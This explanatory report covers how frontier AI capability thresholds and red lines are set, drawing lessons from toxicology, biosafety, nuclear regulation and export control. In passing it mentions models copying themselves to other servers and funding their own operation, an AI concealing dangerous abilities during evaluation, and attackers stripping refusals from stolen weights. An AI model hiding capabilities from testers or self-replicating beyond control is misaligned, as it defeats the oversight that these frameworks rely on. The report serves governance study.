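# How capability thresholds and red lines for AI are set and justified

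## What capability thresholds and red lines are

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government has said in advance will require stronger safeguards or a new decision. A red line is an ability, behavior or use that someone has declared unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Both terms are used in governing frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their day, and concern severe harms: biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Developers publish their thresholds in documents generally called safety frameworks.

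Capability thresholds use what a model can do as a proxy for risk, because people can test a new model's abilities but cannot directly measure the odds that it will contribute to a catastrophe. The developer promises that if a model has a given capability, it will not release the model, or in some cases continue training it, without specified protections. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, divides this promise into two parts. The company names the conditions under which continuing could be too dangerous, and it commits to reduce the risk or stall if those conditions arise. The promise has to come early because protections against weapons misuse can take a long time to build, and because a company with a finished model to sell will find it harder to conclude that the model is dangerous.

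### Risk, compute, capability and outcome

A threshold need not be defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry association, describes the alternatives and their trade-offs in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The most direct option is a risk threshold, a limit on harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity. An invented example is "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that this model contributes to an event killing a thousand people." Aviation regulators can set such limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable records or understanding of how their models fail, and the Forum concluded that risk thresholds, though closest to what people care about, are for now very hard to apply.

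The training-compute threshold, at the other end, is based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, and more computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms allow a developer to build a dangerous model below the threshold, and plenty of harmless models are above it. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

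Capability thresholds fall between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, which largely explains why they have become the most common type. Testers can measure an ability more easily than a probability of disaster, and an ability such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen is a better indicator of danger than the number of operations used to train a model. But capability thresholds can miss who gets access to the model and what they connect it to after release.

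In a variant published in February 2025, Meta starts with outcomes it regards as catastrophic, such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons. It then describes scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and assesses whether its model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that adds nothing to what people can already do with other tools would not count.

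Unlike all of these, a red line forbids something regardless of the safeguards in place. For example, some developers test whether a model could copy itself onto other servers and earn the money to keep itself running. One company might treat that ability as a capability threshold and add monitoring and containment once a model reached it. A treaty would set a red line if it forbade anyone to build such a model, however well contained. Some company rules come close to being red lines. Meta has said that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. That is still a threshold, since adequate mitigation would allow the work to continue.

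Experts use these terms in different ways. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied definitions before questioning 166 experts. It defines a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with the mitigations adequate to them, and a red line by abilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations, but it warns that neither definition is universally accepted. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a level of capability paired with its safeguards, while others mean only the level and treat the safeguards as a response to it. The second usage is useful because it lets critics ask separately whether the level is in the right place and whether the safeguards are good enough.

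Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels." Meta uses "risk thresholds" but defines its high and moderate ones by how much a model helps an attacker. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic risk tiers" for levels that it requires companies to define by capability. Comparing two frameworks by their vocabulary alone can therefore easily mislead.

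### From a threat to a decision

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how a threshold works. A developer starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI ability could lead to severe harm, including the actor and the steps involved. In this case, someone with modest training wants to produce and spread a pathogen but lacks the practical know-how, and a chatbot provides the guidance that would otherwise have to come from a skilled colleague.

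The developer derives the threshold from the threat model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

A developer can't safely test whether a model would help novices make a weapon by letting them try, so it chooses indicators, which are measurable test results that count as evidence that the threshold is near or crossed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic used several indicators for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It measured how much the model helped novices in trials, tested how well the model could automate the work of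 acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of biology research questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices who have only a search engine get 20% of the steps in an acquisition plan right, and novices who also have the model get 50%. The 20% is the baseline, which is how well novices do without the model. The improvement over the baseline is the uplift, here a factor of 2.5. If the developer had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2 would count as a warning, this result would exceed that threshold.

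Safeguards come next. For this threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, release it with the safeguards, hold it back or stop work on it. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

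Two of these steps depend heavily on judgment. Someone with a correct written plan may still fail to produce the pathogen, so people at the company must decide whether a factor of 2.5 on the test amounts to "significant" help in practice. They must also decide whether the filters are hard enough to get around.

### How the practice spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined capability levels, assigned each one a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024.

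Later that month, the practice came close to being an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks, to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary and left each company to define "intolerable". Pistillo also notes that 17 Chinese developers made parallel voluntary commitments in 2024, including a promise to define safety risk baselines.

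When METR first compared the frameworks, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed ones. By December 2025 there were twelve, and four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Some signatories had not kept their promise to publish a framework. That month, ten months after the deadline, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as signatories without one.

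METR also counted what the twelve frameworks contained as of December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
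| Testing meant to draw out full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | none |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Across these rows, only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had a capability threshold and both kinds of halting condition. The count slightly overstates the field's commitments, because it records whether a company has written something on the subject, not how firm the wording is. The halting rows also need to be recounted, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. In version 2.2, the company still described its 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates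 what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

GovAI, a research center on AI governance, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Under both the law and the code, developers must have thresholds but choose where to set them.

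Three company documents matter most for what follows.

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, built around a table that sets capability thresholds beside the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic supplements it with published safety goals and periodic Risk Reports.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, dates from April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with the "High" and "Critical" thresholds described above. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.
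- Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026. The framework is a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, an ability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took protective measures, and for responding when it does.

Even a company's own threshold can be hard to locate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), stating that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what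 it had observed in current ones.

### The choices behind a threshold

Toxicologists, biosafety officers, nuclear regulators and export-control authorities were drawing lines of this kind long before AI developers were, and they had to settle many of the same matters. Anyone who sets a threshold for AI has to choose:

1. how much harm is tolerable, and whether to put a number on it;
2. whose abilities count, since help that transforms a novice's chances may be worthless to an expert or a state laboratory;
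3. whether to describe the dangerous ability in words or to tie the threshold to a measurable result;
4. which baseline to use, whether a world without AI, the tools of some fixed year, or whatever rival and open models already offer;
5. how to treat dangers that need no human attacker, such as models acting autonomously or speeding up AI research itself;
6. which safeguards the threshold triggers, and what evidence would show that they are adequate;
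7. whether anything should be off limits regardless of safeguards;
8. whether crossing the line leads to a fixed response or to a fresh judgment of the case;
9. who draws the line, who is consulted, and who determines that a model has crossed it;
10. when the line may move, and what stops a developer from moving it simply because a model has arrived there.

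## How toxicology, biosafety, nuclear safety and export control draw their lines

All four fields had to turn a general danger into something an official could measure or check. Toxicologists had the easiest job because they could give a chemical to animals and watch what happened.

### Toxicology: a measured dose and a margin

To decide how much of a chemical people can safely swallow every day, toxicologists feed it to groups of animals at several doses. The highest dose at which they find no significant harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or no-effect dose for short. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper by the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains how to get from that dose to a limit for people. Assessors divide it by uncertainty factors, normally 10 for each gap between the experiment and the people they want to protect:

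- 10 because some people are more sensitive than others;
- 10 if the evidence comes from animals;
- 10 if the study was too short to show the effects of long-term exposure;
- 10 if even the lowest dose did harm, so that nobody has found a no-effect dose.

Risk assessors can apply a further factor of up to 10 for other weaknesses in the data. The result is the reference dose, an estimate of the daily intake likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime, even for sensitive groups.

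Suppose, with invented numbers, that rats in a lifelong study show no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives a human limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day. If the study had lasted only 90 days, the limit would be 0.005. If the rats in that 90-day study had also shown harm at every dose, including 5 milligrams, the limit would be 0.0005.

A poor experiment can make a chemical look safer when the limit is based on the no-effect dose. If a dose harms one animal in 20, a study that gives it to 10 animals has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong, while a study of 50 animals has only an 8% chance. The benchmark dose largely fixes this. Assessors fit a curve to all the results, choose in advance a size of effect (say, liver damage in an extra 10% of animals), and calculate the limit from the lower end of the range of doses that could plausibly cause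 it. Fewer animals mean a wider range and therefore a stricter limit. Chiu (2020), in a presentation on probabilistic risk assessment, listed seven guidance documents from American, European and international bodies to show that experts now generally prefer this method.

EPA used this method for the GenX chemicals, which manufacturers use to make nonstick coatings. In 2021 it calculated that a human dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day corresponded to the benchmark dose for liver damage in mice. It divided this by 3,000, the product of four factors: 10 for sensitive people, 3 for the remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for the short study and 10 for gaps in the research. That gave a reference dose of 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram per day, or about 0.2 micrograms a day for an adult weighing 70 kilograms. EPA also set a limit for shorter exposures, based on the same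 evidence of harm, according to its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023). This second limit is ten times higher because EPA could drop the factor for the short study.

These limits look more precise than they are. EPA acknowledged in 1993 that scientists seem to have chosen the original safety factors rather arbitrarily, although later data gave them some support. Most toxicologists treated the resulting limit as a crude estimate whose uncertainty could span a factor of ten. EPA offices sometimes chose different factors and reached different limits for the same chemical, which led to accusations of tampering with the science. EPA responded partly by renaming the "acceptable daily intake" the "reference dose" and leaving managers, who could also weigh costs and benefits, to decide what was acceptable.

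Regulators set limits for carcinogens differently. Most poisons do harm only after overwhelming the body's defenses, for instance by killing a large share of the cells that perform some function, so a low enough dose does essentially nothing. But EPA assumes that a few molecular events in a single cell can start a cancer, so any dose carries some small risk. Regulators therefore have to choose a tolerable risk and calculate the dose that produces it. If each milligram per kilogram per day added a 10% lifetime chance of cancer (another invented number), and regulators accepted one extra case per million people, the limit would be 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram per day.

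Setting a capability threshold assumes that AI ability, like the dose of an ordinary poison, adds negligible danger below some level. That is plausible for biological weapons, where a novice fails unless every step works, but less plausible for cyberattacks, where each gain in a model's skill probably lets attackers break into a few more systems.

AI developers have no equivalent of dose data. No experiment has shown at what test score a model would lead to an attack, so developers can't say how large a safety margin should be. Their tests can also miss what they are looking for, just as a weak toxicology study can miss harm and set the no-effect dose too high. Testers who make little effort to draw out a model's abilities will find few of them. A developer could adapt toxicology's correction by assuming that a thinly tested model is more capable than its scores suggest.

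### Biosafety: agents, procedures and laboratories

Biosafety officers sort microbes into categories instead of calculating a dose. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses four risk groups. Group 1 microbes don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Group 4 microbes, such as the Marburg virus, cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment or vaccine.

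Laboratories that work with microbes operate at one of four containment levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench and wash their hands. Level 2 adds restricted access, and staff use ventilated safety cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air. At level 3, the building draws air inward, and staff do all open work with microbes inside cabinets. At level 4, staff work in an isolated zone, where they either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle microbes through gloves in a sealed cabinet.

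A group 3 microbe often belongs in a level 3 laboratory, but the matching numbers are only a starting point. The US government's standard manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, tells laboratories to consider the procedure as well as the microbe. Technicians can do some work on a tuberculosis patient's sputum at level 2 if it doesn't create an aerosol. Growing the same bacteria in culture requires level 3, because it produces far more of them in a concentrated form. An experiment can also change the microbe. After researchers made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, NIH required a stricter version of level 3 for work on such strains in 2013. In its 2020 laboratory manual, the World Health Organization moved away from the fixed link between groups and levels and gave priority to assessing the risk of each piece of work.

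Biosafety levels are defensible mainly because the microbes are familiar. Doctors know how tuberculosis spreads and how often it kills, laboratories have decades of records of accidental infections, and an inspector can check whether air is flowing into the lab. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on this system, but a new frontier model has no such history. Its developer has to discover its abilities by testing, and users may find more after release.

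*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) raises the further problem that an AI system might conceal a dangerous ability during tests, which no virus does.

The lesson about procedures applies better to AI. The same model can run as a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, as that chatbot with control of laboratory equipment, or as a stolen copy whose refusals an attacker has removed. These three cases differ in risk as much as a sputum sample and a flask of cultured bacteria do.

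### Nuclear safety: goals, proxies and bands

Until 1975, American regulators had no method for estimating how much risk they were accepting from a nuclear reactor. They relied on pessimistic assumptions about accidents and on several layers of protection, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* provided a method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. To use invented numbers, if a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pump fails to start 1 time in 100, its backup fails 1 time in 10 and these failures are independent, the reactor loses its cooling in this way once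 in a million years.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to adopt numerical goals. The NRC published a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

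The NRC added two health objectives to show what "significant" meant. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. An industry method for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, turns these into yearly limits of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. These limits imply that an American's yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000 for accidental death and 1 in 500 for cancer death.

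The NRC chose 0.1% because it considered that low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern, rather than deriving it from data. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal had instead compared nuclear plants with coal plants. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same electricity, with a goal of fewer than 2.

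Engineers cannot easily design a pump around a neighbor's risk of cancer. In 1987, the committee proposed a hierarchy that linked the goals to properties of the reactor itself:

| Level | What it limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in words | Added risk to individuals and society | none |
| Health objectives | Prompt deaths and cancer deaths near the plant | 0.1% of the risk from other causes |
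| Large release | A major escape of radioactive material | less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
| Core damage | Loss of cooling that severely damages the fuel | less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Containment | A large release once the core has melted | less than 1 in 10 |

The lower figures were inconsistent. A 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage and a 1 in 10 chance that containment then fails give a 1 in 100,000 chance of a release, ten times the one-in-a-million figure for large releases. In 1993, the NRC's staff concluded that a limit of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, however they defined a large release, and the NRC stopped trying to define one. Its staff later proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for large early releases, which happen before people nearby can evacuate, having estimated from existing risk studies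 that this would meet the objective for prompt deaths. AI developers who derive a capability threshold from a tolerable level of harm may face the same difficulty. The threshold can end up far from the level of harm it is meant to represent, and detecting the gap requires a calculation that connects the two.

In 1990, the NRC concluded that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and it licenses individual plants based on whether they comply with those regulations. An AI company that let a single probability estimate determine whether to release a model would be relying on that estimate more heavily than the NRC relies on its own, and with worse data.

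Two gaps in the American goals matter a great deal for AI. The 1983 version left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks, but many AI thresholds concern deliberate harm. The health objectives also measure the risk to an average individual, not the number of people who could die at once, so a plant with 1,000 neighbors and a plant with a million can meet the same objective. In 1980, the advisory committee wanted to give extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people quickly. The final health objectives contain no such weighting, and leaving it out would be hard to defend for an engineered pandemic.

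British regulators use risk bands instead of a single goal. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces these bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures for a member of the public. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between them, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, the operator must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator whose plant poses a risk of 1 in 100,000 must therefore show why it could not reasonably do more, even though the risk is below the upper limit.

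HSE has explained that the limits for nuclear power need not apply elsewhere because people accept some hazards more readily than others, although its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the general approach beyond nuclear power. According to *The new safety assessment principles*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, nuclear inspectors renamed their "basic safety limits" as "basic safety levels", which an operator may exceed if it has an extremely robust case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

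A middle band would suit AI in one respect, because a company whose model scores just below a capability threshold may owe nothing extra, whereas a British operator in the middle band always has to justify not reducing its risk further. But using a band still requires a risk estimate, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear method works only if analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some AI accidents might be too large or irreversible to learn from. They also scored twelve AI developers' frameworks and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

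### Export control: a limit between two moving bounds

During the 1990s, the United States restricted sales of fast computers that might help another country design nuclear weapons or break codes. It set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the seller could calculate from the computer's design. Officials could therefore tell whether a computer exceeded a limit without testing it or knowing how the buyer would use it.

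The difficulty was that ordinary computers kept getting faster. These were the limits above which a seller needed a license to export to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia:

| Decision | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

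The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, partly because officials considered foreign availability. Under this principle, if buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity, a control costs domestic manufacturers sales without denying anyone the technology. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that officials had become less concerned about nuclear weapons.

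In a 1995 study for the US government, Stanford researchers Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a rule for setting the performance limit in export controls on computers. The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computers that have become too common, too small or too easy to buy abroad for governments to control. The upper bound is the performance that the dangerous uses require. A sensible limit lies between the two. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, no performance limit will work, and governments have to protect themselves in some other way.

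The researchers judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security applications ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, and others needed 10,000 or more, which left little room to set a limit. The government set its limit at 7,000, the level the researchers expected to be beyond control within two years.

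The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticized the study in 1998. It found too little evidence that fast computers were beyond control, and said the study had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with them. Both criticisms apply to any limit of this kind, because a manufacturer gains from claiming that its product is available everywhere, and a list of dangerous uses gives little information about who can carry them out.

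Buyers and sellers also adapted to performance limits on computers. Buyers could link many cheap machines to do some of the work of a controlled one. Sellers can design products that fall just under the limit. In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the connection between chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, a version with a slower connection, and the government tightened the rule in October 2023.

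The closest AI equivalent is the training-compute threshold, which goes out of date in much the same way. Under Goodman and colleagues' rule, a capability threshold would also need a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound would be what openly available models can already do, which anyone can test by downloading them. Rival companies complicate this bound, and Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure risk relative to their competitors. The upper bound is much harder to find. The Stanford researchers could ask weapons designers and military agencies what computers they used, but nobody has a comparable record of how capable a model must be before it could enable a novice to produce a pathogen.

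## Working back from an acceptable level of harm

American nuclear regulators first decided how much harm they would tolerate, then looked for reactor properties that would keep harm below that level. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI developers follow the same order when setting capability thresholds. Under their method, a developer first sets a risk threshold, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then maps how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm and estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer decides what to train and release mainly by testing models against it.

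The method might work as follows for biological weapons, using invented numbers. A developer will accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year that its model leads to an attack killing at least 1,000 people. Five groups of novices would seriously attempt such an attack each year, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The developer can therefore tolerate an extra 1 in 5,000 chance per group, which brings each group's total chance to about 1 in 4,800. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model would multiply a novice group's chance of success by 21.

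The same calculation can account for safeguards. If filters and account checks would keep the model away from 90% of these groups, the developer could tolerate a model that raised the remaining groups' odds to about 1 in 500. But nobody has a good count of such groups, and if there were 50 rather than five, the threshold without safeguards would drop from a 21-fold improvement to a threefold one.

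### Reasons for starting from harm, and the main weakness

A developer that picks its thresholds one at a time cannot tell whether they are equally strict. It might demand heavy safeguards for a small risk of cyberattack and light ones for a much larger risk of a pandemic. Koessler and colleagues argue that stating both limits in the same units, such as expected deaths, would let the developer spend its safety budget consistently. They also criticize companies for asking whether a capability could cause a disaster without asking how likely that is. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defenses.

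The paper's other main reason for setting a limit in advance is that a company with a finished model and a risk estimate has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes that harder, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, an honest estimate of 1 in 500 would block the release, while slightly more optimistic assumptions about attackers would bring the estimate under the limit. The paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

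The paper concedes that AI risk estimates are still unreliable and calls this the main limitation of risk thresholds. It notes that accident records are scarce, model failures are poorly understood, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

The problem persists. The EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods of risk modeling without specifying them. Jackson and colleagues, drawing partly on a workshop they held with 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods qualify.

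For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company might also estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives companies back much of the discretion that a limit set in advance was supposed to remove.

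### Choosing the tolerable level

A risk limit means little unless its author specifies the harms and the period it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is almost the same as the old total of 90. An AI developer with separate limits for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control should likewise add them up. Risks also add up across companies. If twelve developers each accepted an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 84 per year.

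The period matters because a limit on harm within 12 months would exclude a weapons project that takes three years.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have chosen their acceptable risk levels by copying other industries or countries. This has led to rough agreement on the risk to any one person, with many regulators using 1 in a million per year. But limits vary widely for accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Severe AI harms fall into this second group, so a developer that wanted to copy an existing limit could find one to support almost any decision.

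Other regulators have looked at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. This is hard to apply to AI because drivers choose the risk and benefit from the trip, whereas most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no say in whether a company released a model.

Cost-benefit analysis tries to count the benefits directly. Maritime regulators did this by using company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculating aviation's revenue per death, and applying that ratio to shipping. If airlines earned $2 billion for every death, a shipping sector with annual revenue of $50 billion could tolerate 25 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis because its benefits may have no equal in other industries, but they note that revenue would miss many of those benefits, such as basic scientific advances. Measuring benefit by revenue would also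 let a company raise its permitted number of deaths by selling more subscriptions.

Whatever the method, someone must decide whether one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator sets its limits as if it is. An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per year, but the limit for one that kills 100 people is 1 in 10 million, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. A limit for engineered pandemics could use the same rule.

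A different tradition sets no tolerable probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit their source. This avoids having to estimate probabilities, but it leaves no way to compare the risk with the benefits.

### Harm levels in law and company policy

Lawmakers have defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the level at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident. Two companies have published their own figures, which Stelling and colleagues quote in their assessment of company frameworks.

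| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm | Numerical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion | none |
| xAI | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion | none |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | none |

The xAI figures cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's figures define what it means by "severe harm." A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property would do 50 times the damage set by California's level but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI still has to comply with California's law, but its own thresholds are meant for much larger disasters.

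The empty last column is the more serious gap. If a company promises to prevent catastrophes but doesn't say how unlikely they must be, it has not said how much risk it will accept.

Stelling and colleagues looked for such statements in twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored each section first, and two others checked the scores. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

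Most companies described in words what they wanted to prevent. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% for this, and Meta scored 75% because it lists specific catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. But no company combined severity with probability, and none documented how it chose its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk for its misalignment thresholds because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

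The assessors also checked whether companies had shown in advance that their thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated level. No company had, though Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% for explaining how its security levels related to particular threats. So, on paper, no company had carried out the derivation that Koessler and colleagues recommend.

These scores measure what companies published. A company might have an unpublished internal risk limit, and a company with a well-written limit might ignore it. The assessment also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

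### An expected-harm model for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to do the calculation themselves. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

They do this with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, higher if anyone can download it, and lower if the developer restricts access.

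For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. One type, stealing passwords through fake emails, accounts for 80 million attempts a year. Of these, 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion.

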